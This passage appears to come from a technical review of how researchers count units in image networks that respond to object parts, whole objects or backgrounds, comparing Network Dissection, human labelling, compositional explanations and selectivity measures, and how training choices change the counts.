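Later work on vision transformers supports the idea that the training task affects how much a network learns about parts. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2023) compared seven networks of the same design. One was trained on labelled photographs. The others were trained without labels, by matching different crops of the same photograph, filling in hidden patches, or both. The network trained on labels was better than most of the others at recognising whole objects but worse than most of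 them at recognising parts. For instance, it scored 0.4 percentage points higher than DINO, a network trained by matching crops, at outlining whole objects, but 1.6 points lower at outlining parts.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that crops and hidden patches often contain just a part of an object, so these tasks force the network to represent parts to infer the rest, whereas training with a label for the whole object does not. These results concern the full set of activations, so they don't show whether the networks trained without labels have more single units that detect parts.

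### Parts that people saw

The two annotators named 59 of the 105 parts at least once when they labeled the filters. They also named the 29 parts that PASCAL-Part lacks. Of the 34 parts that pass the AP test, 24 also appear in the human labels.

| | Seen by annotators | Not seen by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| AP above 30% | 24 | 10 |
| AP of 30% or less | 35 | 36 |

The annotators saw 71% of the parts that had a good detector and 49% of those that did not. The two tests therefore agree only somewhat more often than they would by chance and appear to measure rather different things.

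The human test is easier to pass. Only a filter's ten strongest responses counted, and the size of the bright area didn't matter as long as the annotator recognised what it was on. Suppose there are 400 horse ears, and a filter's ten strongest responses fall on ten different ears but none of its other responses fall on ears. An annotator would label it an ear filter, although its recall and AP are both 2.5%.

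This explains the 35 parts that only the annotators found, but not the ten that only the automatic test found. Some of the ten may need several filters, none of which is consistent enough on its own to get a label. Others may be large regions that people don't think of as parts. PASCAL-Part counts the left side of a car as a part, but a person who sees a bright patch there is more likely to type "door" or "window". And if a torso passes the test only because the regression uses the usual location of torsos, the annotators had no torso filter to find.

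## What shares do counts over all images find?

Other researchers judged each filter once over a large mixed collection of photographs, instead of once for every kind of object. A wheel detector then counts as one part filter, and photographs without wheels do not count against it. Depending on the method, between two fifths and three quarters of the filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer match some concept, but few match parts. When people checked the labels for one version of AlexNet, about 6% of that layer's filters responded to parts.

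### Sixty image regions per unit

In the study that also measured receptive fields, Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained to sort ImageNet photographs by object and the other trained to sort 2.4 million photographs from the Places collection into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets. For each unit, the researchers took the 60 images that activated it most strongly and marked the region in each that had activated it. They showed these regions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

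The worker named the theme that the regions had in common, in any words, and marked the images that did not fit it. The worker then put the theme into one of six categories:

- simple elements and colours, such as horizontal lines or blue
- materials and textures, such as wood or a square grid
- regions and surfaces, such as road or grass
- object parts, such as a head or a leg
- objects, such as a car or a person
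- scenes, such as a kitchen or a corridor

To catch careless answers, the researchers added three images that the unit did not respond to. Workers could submit only after marking all three as not fitting.

A unit's precision was the share of its images that fitted the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. If the images behave like random draws, a unit whose strong activations fall on its theme half of the time has about one chance in 15,000 of reaching 45 images out of 60 (75%) by luck, and one in six of reaching seven crops out of ten. But workers chose the theme after seeing the images, so they could pick one broad enough to fit most of them.

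In both networks, the early layers had more units for colours and simple elements, and the later layers had more for objects and scenes. The object-trained network had more part units than the scene-trained one, with the highest share around the fourth layer. The scene-trained network had more object units, although its training photographs had no object labels.

Both results fit the suggestion by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues that networks learn parts only as far as their task requires. A bed is roughly a part of a bedroom, as a wheel is part of a car. When Zhou and colleagues removed as much as they could from photographs of bedrooms without changing the network's answer, the bed remained in 87% of them. They also identified the objects that best distinguish one kind of scene from another. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most informative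 one (0.84) than with how common it was in the photographs (0.54).

In the last layer of the scene-trained network, 141 of the 256 units responded to objects, and many responded to the same object as other units. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a particular type. The object-trained network had 15 units for dogs and several more for dogs' bodies and legs, which fits ImageNet's many animal classes.

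### How Network Dissection matches units to concepts

Asking people about every unit is impractical in networks with thousands of them, so *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the labelling. For every concept on a long list, the method measures how well each unit outlines that concept in photographs.

The list comes from Broden, a collection assembled for the study from five existing sets of labelled images, including PASCAL-Part. Broden has 1,197 concepts in six categories, and most labels apply to individual pixels. For instance, a pixel on the front left leg of a black cat has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Labels for textures and scenes apply to whole images.

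| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to more than 1,197, probably because some words appear in more than one category. The "object" category includes grass, sky and road, which are background in a photograph of a cow or a car.

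For each unit, the method has four steps:

1. Run the network on every image in Broden and record the unit's activation at every position. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image, interpolating between its values, and mark the pixels where the activation reaches the threshold.
3. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels that have a given label, and calculate the IoU over the whole collection.
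4. Repeat the comparison for every concept and keep the one with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept.

If M(x) is the set of marked pixels in image x, and L(x) is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, the score is

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The sums cover only images with at least one label from the concept's category. An image with no texture labels, for example, doesn't affect the score for "striped".

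The threshold makes units comparable, because every unit gets the same total marked area however strong its activations are. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 169 positions per image, so 0.5% is less than one position per image on average. If a unit for wheels had all its strong activations in one image out of twenty, it would have about 17 marked positions in each of those images, a tenth of the grid.

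An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share 8% of their area, whereas Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues required an IoU of 0.4 for each detection. But 0.04 is still well above chance. If a unit and a concept each covered 0.5% of the pixels and were unrelated, their IoU would be about 0.0025.

A unit with a low IoU can also be informative. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found a unit for aeroplanes with an IoU of only 0.09. That unit alone separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from all the others with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A coarse feature map can show that an aeroplane is present without tracing its outline.

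Units cannot match some concepts because their marked area is fixed. If a concept covers less than about 0.02% of the pixels, even a perfect unit would have an IoU below 0.04, because most of its marked area would lie outside the concept. Some small parts, such as eyes, could fail for this reason. A concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels is too large for any unit to match. These limits are approximate, since a unit may be more active in the images that count towards a concept than in other images.

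The method can also undercount parts because each unit keeps only its best label. A unit that responds to dogs' faces might match both "dog" and "head", but it counts as a part unit only if "head" has the higher IoU. A unit that responds to something Broden does not list cannot be counted as a detector for it. Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This supports comparisons between networks more than it supports any particular share.

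### The shares that people confirmed

The researchers checked the automatic labels against human ones for the scene-trained AlexNet. Three people had written a short description of each unit, and the researchers kept the most common one, or the most confident one if the three disagreed. Other people then judged whether the description was valid. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the extended version of the study, give the number of units of each type that passed this check:

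| Type of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| No valid description | 39 | 130 | 137 | 126 | 62 |
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

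In layer 5, 194 of the 256 units (76%) had a valid description. Object units make up 45% of the layer, texture units 9%, scene units 8%, part units 6%, colour units 5% and material units 3%. The share of part units rises from 3% in layer 3 to 4% in layer 4 and 6% in layer 5.

The 6% is closer in meaning to the 51% of filters that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found to respond to a part in at least one class. Their 7% is a more similar number, but it is an average over object classes. The networks also differ, and one trained on scenes should have fewer units that respond to parts.

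There are only 16 part units, so a few judgements can noticeably change the percentages. A second group of people accepted the human descriptions for 14 of these units (88%) and the automatic labels for 12 (75%). Over all 194 units, they accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the automatic labels. For texture units, they accepted only 39% of the automatic labels.

Sometimes the human and automatic labels differ but are both reasonable. People described one fourth-layer unit by a pattern, "horizontal lines", while the automatic method named an object, "crosswalk". For another, people named an object, "windows", and the automatic method gave a pattern, "chequered".

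The automatic method also finds fewer units than people do. For a scene-trained AlexNet, the researchers' laboratory, MIT CSAIL, lists 99 of the 256 units in the last layer (39%) as matching a concept, about half as many as the 194 with a valid human description. If people accepted 71% of the automatic labels for those 194 units, about 138 had an acceptable one. The 0.04 threshold therefore appears to exclude some units whose automatic labels people would accept.

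### Parts and background in the published lists

The laboratory has published results for each unit in dozens of networks. Readers can use these to count the units that respond to object parts and compare them with the units that respond to grass, sky and road, three common kinds of background.

| What the AlexNet learned from | Layer | Units that match | Concepts | Part units | Grass, sky and road units |
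|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object labels | 1 | 13 of 96 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Object and scene labels | 3 | 110 of 384 | 40 | 7 | 15 |
| Sound in video | 5 | 48 of 256 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| Camera motion ("moving") | 5 | 60 of 256 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Camera motion ("egomotion") | 5 | 37 of 256 | 13 | 0 | 2 |

The most detailed comparison is for MIT CSAIL's network trained on both objects and scenes. In its third layer, 2% of the units match a part and 4% match grass, sky or road. The seven part units respond to wheels (two), heads (two), a neck, hair and a window pane, while 68 units match textures. Lowering the IoU threshold from 0.04 to roughly 0.025 would raise the number of matching units from 110 to 195 and of part units from seven to 15. Parts would still make up less than a tenth of the matches.

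In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba count 49 object units in the last layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, or 19% of the layer. These units match 21 different objects. Dogs are the most common, and the others include grass, sky and road. The scene-trained network has 81 object units. In MIT CSAIL's list for a scene-trained network, five units match grass and three match road, together 3% of the layer, and six more match trees.

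A unit labelled "sky" may not respond specifically to sky. In the network trained on object labels, MIT CSAIL lists a first-layer unit as a sky detector, with an IoU of 0.06. The unit covers a patch of only 11 by 11 pixels, so it can't distinguish the sky from a blue wall or a smooth pale surface. Yet its score is as high as that of the best tree unit in the last layer of the scene-trained network.

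A match with grass is also weak evidence that training has produced a grass detector. In the fourth layer of a network that had barely begun to learn, MIT CSAIL lists 166 of 384 units as detectors, at least 19 of them for grass. The best grass unit there had an IoU of 0.14, slightly higher than the best one in the last layer of the trained network. Grass often fills a large area with fine green texture, and a nearly random filter may respond more strongly to that than to smooth surfaces.

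As training continued, the last layer came to match more varied concepts without matching many more units:

| Stage of training | Units that match | Concepts | Grass units | Road units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (MIT CSAIL) | 88 of 256 | 29 | 10 | – |
| Later (MIT CSAIL) | 102 of 256 | 64 | 6 | 4 |
| Latest (MIT CSAIL) | 99 of 256 | 61 | 5 | 3 |

Early in training, nine more units matched the sky. Some units switched from responding to background to responding to objects. Unit 74, for example, first responded to roads and later became the layer's best car detector. The extended study by Zhou and colleagues found that object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, each with a batch of 256 images. They found no general progression from texture detectors to part or object detectors.

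### Counting concepts instead of units

The comparisons between networks mostly use a different measure, the number of distinct concepts that at least one unit matches. Fifteen units that match dogs therefore count as one concept. This measures how varied a layer's detectors are, but it is a poor guide to what share of the units detect parts.

In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues counted concepts in a VGG16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They changed the method by marking the highest 1% of activations instead of the highest 0.5%, and by outlining 1,825 concepts with a separate network instead of using hand-drawn labels. The separate network allowed them to test many more concepts, but any mistakes in its outlines also affect the scores.

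| Type of concept | Two layers before the last | Last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 28 | 51 |
| Parts | 25 | 22 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 |

Parts make up 22 of the 93 matched concepts in the last layer, or 24%. The share of units that match parts is a different figure. Each unit has only one label, so at least 22 of the layer's 512 units (4%) match a part. The true number is higher because several units can match the same part, as they do for "head".

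The number of part concepts peaks at 25 two layers before the end, then drops slightly to 22, while the number of object concepts nearly doubles. An earlier peak for parts would fit the crowd workers' labels, in which the share of part units is highest around AlexNet's fourth layer. It would also fit the finding by Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues that filters in VGG16's middle layers detect eyes best. But parts don't always peak early. In the human-checked counts for the scene-trained AlexNet, the share of part units keeps rising up to the last layer.

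Bau and colleagues found a different balance in a network that generates pictures of kitchens. In the layer with the most matches, 41 units matched parts and 19 matched whole objects. This may be because the network has to draw an oven's door and hob in the right places, whereas a classifier needs only enough evidence that an oven is there. However, the networks being compared also have very different designs.

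### What changes the counts

Deeper networks match more concepts. On the last convolutional layer, Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet (152 layers) first, followed by DenseNet (161 layers), VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Part of ResNet and DenseNet's lead comes from having more units in that layer. VGG matches the most concepts relative to its number of units.

The counts of object units show how much the choice of measure matters. The figures below come from the shorter study by Zhou, Bau and Torralba:

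| Network | Training photographs | Object units | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Objects (ImageNet) | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Scenes (Places) | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | Objects (ImageNet) | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Scenes (Places) | 774 | 84 |

When trained on objects, ResNet has more than 17 times as many object units as AlexNet, but these units detect less than four times as many different objects. ResNet has about eleven units per object, compared with two or three in AlexNet. Training on scenes instead increases the number of different objects detected in both designs, but it increases the number of object units in AlexNet and reduces it in ResNet. The claim that scene training produces more object detectors therefore holds for both designs only if it means detectors for more kinds of objects.

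These counts may also include units that belong mainly to another category. The plotting script that Bau and colleagues released counts a unit in every category where its best IoU is above 0.04. A unit that matches "dog" and "head" would appear under both objects and parts, so adding up the categories would count it twice.

#### Training without labels

Bau and colleagues also tested self-supervised networks, whose training task comes from the data rather than from human labels. One network had to restore the colours of grey photographs, another to put shuffled pieces of an image back in order, and another to predict the sound that goes with a video. The researchers report that none of them matched as many concepts as networks trained with ImageNet or Places labels. The self-supervised networks had many texture units but few object units.

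The training task still affected which units a network had. The network that restored colours had almost no colour units, which is unsurprising because its input was grey. The network trained on sound had units for cars and for people's heads, both of which help predict what a scene sounds like. In MIT CSAIL's list for that network, two units match heads and one matches hair. The lists for the two networks that learned from camera motion, one with 60 matching units and the other with 37, contain no part units.

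This does not necessarily contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that some vision transformers trained without labels represent parts better, because their study did not test single units. The training tasks also differed.

#### Changes to the training procedure

Bau and colleagues trained several versions of a scene-recognising AlexNet to see how training affected their detectors. Starting from different random weights made little difference to the number of detectors. Leaving out dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

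Batch normalisation had a larger effect. It rescales each unit's activations during training to keep them in a similar range. The network with batch normalisation matched far fewer concepts, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% compared with 50.0%). The researchers suggest that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to spread a concept over several units. In a related test, randomly mixing the units' outputs removed most of the matches without losing any information. A low count of part units may therefore reflect how a network distributes information rather than how much it has learned about parts.

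Wider layers match more concepts, up to a point. When the researchers widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and simplified the layers after it, the layer matched considerably more concepts, while accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. Going to 1,024 or 2,048 units brought no significant further increase, so the number of concepts per unit fell. The researchers suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that recognising scenes may not require more.

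#### A second round of training

The AlexNet in the 7% count had gone through a second round of training. Zhou and colleagues studied how such a round changes units. When a network trained on ImageNet to recognize objects was then trained on Places to recognize scenes, 139 of the 256 units in the last layer kept their concept, compared with 135 when the order was reversed.

The other units often changed to something that looked similar. Of the 117 that changed in the move from objects to scenes, 47 changed to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with similar colours. Another 13 changed to a similar kind of object, and only eight had no clear connection with their old concept. One unit switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows.

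These changes suggest that a unit's concept label can change more than the visual pattern it responds to. The unit for white dogs may have responded all along to pale, uneven texture, which usually belonged to a dog in ImageNet and to a waterfall in Places. The changes also mean that the proportions for a network trained only on ImageNet need not apply to the network that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues labelled. But moving from whole photographs to object boxes is probably a smaller change than moving from objects to scenes, so fewer units may have changed their concept.

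### Sorting units by hand

Network Dissection can detect only concepts on its list. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) instead examined the roughly 1,000 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1, a version of GoogLeNet, and created categories to fit what they found. In the first layer, they classified 44% of the units as Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle, and 42% as detectors of contrast between colours. The remaining 14% fitted neither group.

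The later layers in their survey contain units for curves, textures and boundaries between objects, along with a few for eyes and rough head shapes. Many of these categories have no counterpart in Broden, so a curve detector might get a low IoU for every concept on the list even though it behaves consistently and is easy to describe. Sorting by hand makes the categories depend on the researchers' judgement. Also, most part detectors would be expected beyond the early layers.

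### Training each filter to follow one part

All these networks developed part filters without a training objective that directly favoured them. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2018) instead added a term to the objective that pushes each filter in a high layer to respond to one part of one kind of object. The method needs no labels for parts.

The added term compares each feature map with a set of templates. Most templates have a single peak, each at a different position on the grid, and one has no peak. For a filter assigned to cats, the term favours a map with one compact peak when the photograph shows a cat, and a map with no peak when it shows something else. Formally, it rewards high mutual information between the feature maps and the templates, meaning that the map should make it fairly clear which template it matches. A filter that responds to fur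 all over the cat would score poorly on this term, because its map has no single peak.

This shows that the training objective can change the share of part filters, so convolutional layers alone do not determine it. However, the added term rewards any compact response in one place, even if that place is not a named part. A filter for the area between a cat's eyes and nose could satisfy it as well as a filter for the whole head.

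## How far does the way of counting decide the answer?

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found no consistent concept for 78% of the filters in AlexNet's fifth layer. Zhou and colleagues found a valid description for 76% of the units in the same layer of another AlexNet. The two networks were trained on different tasks, but much of the difference between their results comes from how the researchers counted.

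| | Labels per class | Descriptions by people | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's task | Detecting objects | Recognising scenes | Recognising scenes |
| Images judged | Ten strongest crops of one class | Fifteen of the strongest images | All images with labels of the right type |
| Needed for a match | Same concept in seven of ten | Phrase fits most of the images | IoU above 0.04 |
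| Judges | Two experts | Crowd workers | None |
| Concepts allowed | Any | Any | 1,197 |
| What the share counts | Pairs of filter and class | Units | Units |
| Share with a concept | 20% | 76% | 39% |

### One class or all classes

The 78% is a share of filter-class pairs, while the 76% is a share of units. The two results don't contradict each other, because 51% of the filters responded to a part in at least one class, so at least that many responded to some concept.

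Looking at one class at a time also hides filters that respond to whole objects, because every crop on a sheet of dogs shows a dog. If a dog filter was most active on the head in one crop and on the flank in the next, the natural answer was "no". When people described units using images of all kinds, units that respond to objects were by far the largest group, at 45% of the layer.

Mixed images have the opposite bias. If a filter responds to dogs' heads, its strongest images are all of dogs, and a person may just write "dog". On a sheet with only dogs, the same person would have to say what the bright areas had in common and would probably write "head". So the figure of 6% for units that people described as parts may be too low.

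### How many images have to agree

The rules also differ in how consistent a unit has to be. The table below shows how often a unit would pass each rule if its images were random draws from its strong activations. Here, "most" of fifteen images means at least eight. The 45-out-of-60 rule comes from the 2014 study in which crowd workers judged sixty image regions per unit.

| Strong activations that fall on the concept | Passes 7 of 10 | Passes 8 of 15 | Passes 45 of 60 |
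|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 50% | Under 0.1% |
| 60% | 38% | 79% | 1% |
| 70% | 65% | 95% | 24% |
| 80% | 88% | Over 99% | 87% |

The strict and looser rules give nearly the same result for very consistent units, but the choice of rule decides whether a unit that matches its concept 60% of the time passes. About 60% of the units in each layer passed the strict rule in 2014, compared with 76% of the units in the fifth layer under the looser rule. Both figures include the scene-trained AlexNet, so the difference may largely reflect the rule.

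The number of attempts at a description probably matters more than the judges. Most classes in the per-class study had only one annotator, so any pattern that person missed was lost. In the scene-trained network, three people described each unit, which gave three chances of finding a phrase that fitted.

Crowd workers make more careless mistakes. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) checked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers' answers against known labels for easy concepts such as lizards, and found that the workers were wrong about 13% of the time. Errors at that rate would rarely change a verdict based on fifteen images that mostly show the same thing.

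### The network and its task

Changing the network can also change the result. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran their automatic part test on two further networks. An AlexNet trained to detect objects from random starting weights reached a mean AP of 18.2%, compared with 24.2% for the AlexNet first trained on ImageNet. They attribute the lower score to the small size of the detection data set. VGG16 scored 22.1% when trained only to classify images and 26.1% after further training on object boxes. The same further training changed AlexNet's score by only one point.

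Across all the networks in that test, the highest score is about 1.4 times the lowest. The differences are larger under Network Dissection. The 49 object units in the ImageNet-trained AlexNet make up 19% of its last layer, while the 858 in ResNet make up 42% of a 2,048-unit layer, a little over twice the share. Counting part filters in any class instead of in the average class makes a larger difference still, raising their share from 7% to 51% in the same network.

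### Concepts too small or too large to match

Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04 favours concepts of a certain size. Suppose a unit fires on a share *r* of the pixels and a concept covers a share *c* of the same pixels. Their overlap cannot be larger than the smaller area, and their union cannot be smaller than the larger one. The highest possible score is therefore

max IoU = min(*r*, *c*) / max(*r*, *c*)

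The method fixes *r* at 0.5% for every unit. Even a perfect unit can then score no more than this:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 0.02% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.25 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.025 |

Only concepts that cover, on average, between 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels in a photograph can reach the cut-off. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 0.02% is about ten pixels. If eyes cover 100 pixels in one photograph out of ten and are absent from the rest, the average is ten pixels, about the minimum. If only one photograph in twenty shows eyes, the average is five pixels, and no unit can match "eye", however well it detects eyes.

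Wide backgrounds can fail because they are too large. If half of the photographs show sky and it fills 40% of each of those, sky covers 20% of all pixels, and a perfect sky unit scores 0.025. Sky and grass seem to cover less of Broden than that. MIT CSAIL's lists include a sky unit with an IoU of 0.06 and a grass unit with 0.14, which the formula allows only if sky covers at most 8.3% of the pixels and grass at most 3.6%. But the size limit still lowers their scores, so a weak-looking match with sky may be close to the best that any unit could achieve.

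Colours are affected most. Broden labels every pixel with one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9% of the pixels, and a unit that detected it perfectly would score only 0.055. No unit can match a colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels. This may be one reason the automatic method finds so few concepts in early layers. People described 57 of the 96 first-layer units in the scene-trained AlexNet, 36 of them as colours. MIT CSAIL's list for an object-trained AlexNet has only 13 matching units in that layer.

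These limits assume that a unit fires at its average rate on the images that count towards the score. It may fire more often on those images, for example on ones with part labels. A unit that fires on a fraction *r* of the pixels in those images could match parts that cover between 0.04 × *r* and 25 × *r* of them. For a wheel unit that fires on 2% of the pixels in images with part labels, the range is 0.08% to 50%. A higher firing rate makes large parts easier to match and tiny ones harder.

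### What the list of concepts leaves out

Network Dissection has no background category and counts sky, grass and road as objects, so the per-class study would have counted some of its object units as background filters. Whether these concepts are background depends on the task. Grass is background in a photograph labelled "cow", but it helps define a scene labelled "pasture".

Broden has labels for "cat" and "leg" but none for cats' legs. If a tenth of the leg pixels belonged to cats, a perfect detector of cats' legs could score at most 0.1 for "leg". It might score higher for "cat" and count as an object unit.

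Concepts missing from Broden altogether cannot match at all, while the annotators in the per-class study could type any name they knew.

#### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the list of concepts but allowed combinations of them. One unit's description was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The method scores a combination in the same way as a single concept, by calculating the IoU between the pixels that satisfy the formula and the pixels where the unit fires.

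There are too many possible formulas to test them all, so the researchers used a beam search:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of these with one more concept, using AND, OR or AND NOT.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length.

They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. The best single label for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised this to 0.17 and showed that the unit responded to sports grounds in general, including tennis courts and baseball fields but not football fields.

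Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 random units by hand. They judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination and that 31% were polysemantic, firing for at least some unrelated concepts. The 88 meaningful units were of three types:

| Type | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related words | 50 | Towers |
| Unrelated words, but a shared visual pattern | 28 | "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" |
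| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" |

The unit for cradles, buses and fire escapes detects vertical rails, which have no label in Broden. If each unit gets only one label, such a unit could be counted as an object detector, although rails are closer to a piece of an object. Nearly a third of the meaningful units were of this type. Some of the object units in single-label counts may therefore respond to patterns or sub-part patches.

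A longer formula can have a higher IoU without being a better description. The search can keep the shorter formula if an extension doesn't help, so the highest IoU it finds should not fall as the limit on length rises. With more than a thousand concepts to choose from, some additions will raise the IoU by chance. OR also lets the search join several small concepts until their combined area is about as large as the area where the unit fires, which raises the highest possible IoU.

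The beam search can also miss the best formula, because it drops any starting point that isn't among the ten best. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) splits the IoU into components to analyze in more detail how a formula's score arises. The method assumes that a formula never covers a pixel that none of its concepts covers. This allows "water AND NOT blue" but not "NOT blue" on its own.

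### What units do when they fire weakly

The methods described so far mostly examine a unit's strongest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's activations above zero into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a separate three-concept formula for each range. They again used a ResNet-18. A faster search made this practical by cutting the time per unit from more than an hour to less than two minutes.

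| Range of activations | Mean IoU of the best formula | Units with only a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

A default label is a formula such as "black OR blue OR grey", which the search also returns for networks that have learned nothing. In the weakest activation range, almost every unit had a default label. Yet the mean IoU was three times as high as in the strongest range, because large areas of colour easily overlap with large areas of weak activation. A high IoU therefore does not show that a unit has learned a concept.

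At intermediate activation strengths, many units responded to more general versions of what activated them most. Weaker activations often fell on an object's surroundings and stronger ones on the object itself. One unit, for example, responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Whether a unit counts as an object unit or a background unit therefore depends partly on the activation threshold, and lowering the threshold can change its label from object to background even though the network stays the same.

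Other units responded to unrelated things at different activation strengths, such as windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 units polysemantic over the full range of activations, while about 15% responded to related concepts at every strength. Mu and Andreas, looking at the strongest activations, found 31% polysemantic. The 85% comes from a much stricter test, in which one unrelated label out of five is enough for a unit to count as polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective.

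Even the strongest activations overlap little with their labels. When La Rosa and colleagues ran ordinary Network Dissection on the same layer, the chosen label covered on average 14% of the area where a unit fired strongly.

### Do "object detectors" detect objects?

The images that activate a unit most strongly can all show the same thing even if the unit detects it poorly. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs for each of its 1,000 classes. Suppose a unit's top 60 images all show one breed of cat. The other 1,240 or so photographs of that breed may activate the unit weakly or not at all. If the activation threshold is low enough for half of the breed's photographs to pass, and 1% of all other photographs also pass, the unit makes 650 correct detections and about 13,000 false alarms.

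Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested whether units in AlexNet have this problem by comparing several measures of selectivity, including the share of a unit's top images that come from one class. They also measured each unit's hit rate, the share of a class's images that activate it, and its false-alarm rate, the share of other images that do. The most selective units had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both. The same was true of units in VGG16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors. No unit came close to responding to one thing and almost nothing else, as the "grandmother cells" reported earlier in recurrent networks do.

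Gale and colleagues conclude that measures based on hits and false alarms are a better guide to what a unit does. This is a good reason not to call units "detectors", but a weaker reason to doubt that they carry information about objects. Zhou and colleagues had already said that their score measures how well units line up with concepts, not how well a network can tell classes apart.

The aeroplane unit that Bau and colleagues described in 2020 shows how both sides can be right, because it is informative about aeroplanes but would be a terrible detector of them. It separated aeroplanes from ImageNet's other classes with 85.6% accuracy. If its errors were equally common in both groups, it would also fire on 14.4% of images from the 998 classes without aeroplanes. With the same number of images in every class, that would mean about 84 false alarms for every aeroplane it found.

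A filter that responds perfectly to wheels will fire on buses and bicycles as well as cars. These false alarms make it a poor detector of cars, so a low score for object classes doesn't rule out that a filter detects a part.

The choice of measure changes the counts even for a single, clearly defined category. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, Lado and Dobs (2025) used four established measures to count face-selective units in a VGG16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. One requires the response to faces to be at least about twice as strong as the response to other things. Another, called d-prime, divides the difference between the average responses by how much the responses vary. The other two are statistical tests.

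When the researchers counted each position in a feature map separately, the first measure classified up to 20% of positions as face-selective and the other three at most 3%. When they combined the positions into one value per filter, d-prime classified the most filters as selective, up to 35%. Taking the average activation over the map gave fewer selective filters than taking the maximum. Although the measures differed in which filters they classified as selective, the sets of 96 filters chosen by each measure were about equally good for telling 100 faces apart.

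### Testing a description on all images

People who see only the images that activate a unit most strongly can check whether a description fits those images, but not whether the unit responds whenever the description applies. They would accept "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs' ears. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the described concept across all images. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

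Measuring this directly would require people to check every image for every description. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample may contain no examples. The researchers instead sampled more heavily from images that were likely to matter, using the unit's activation and an automatic estimate of whether the concept was present. They weighted each image to correct for the uneven sampling. This reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 30.

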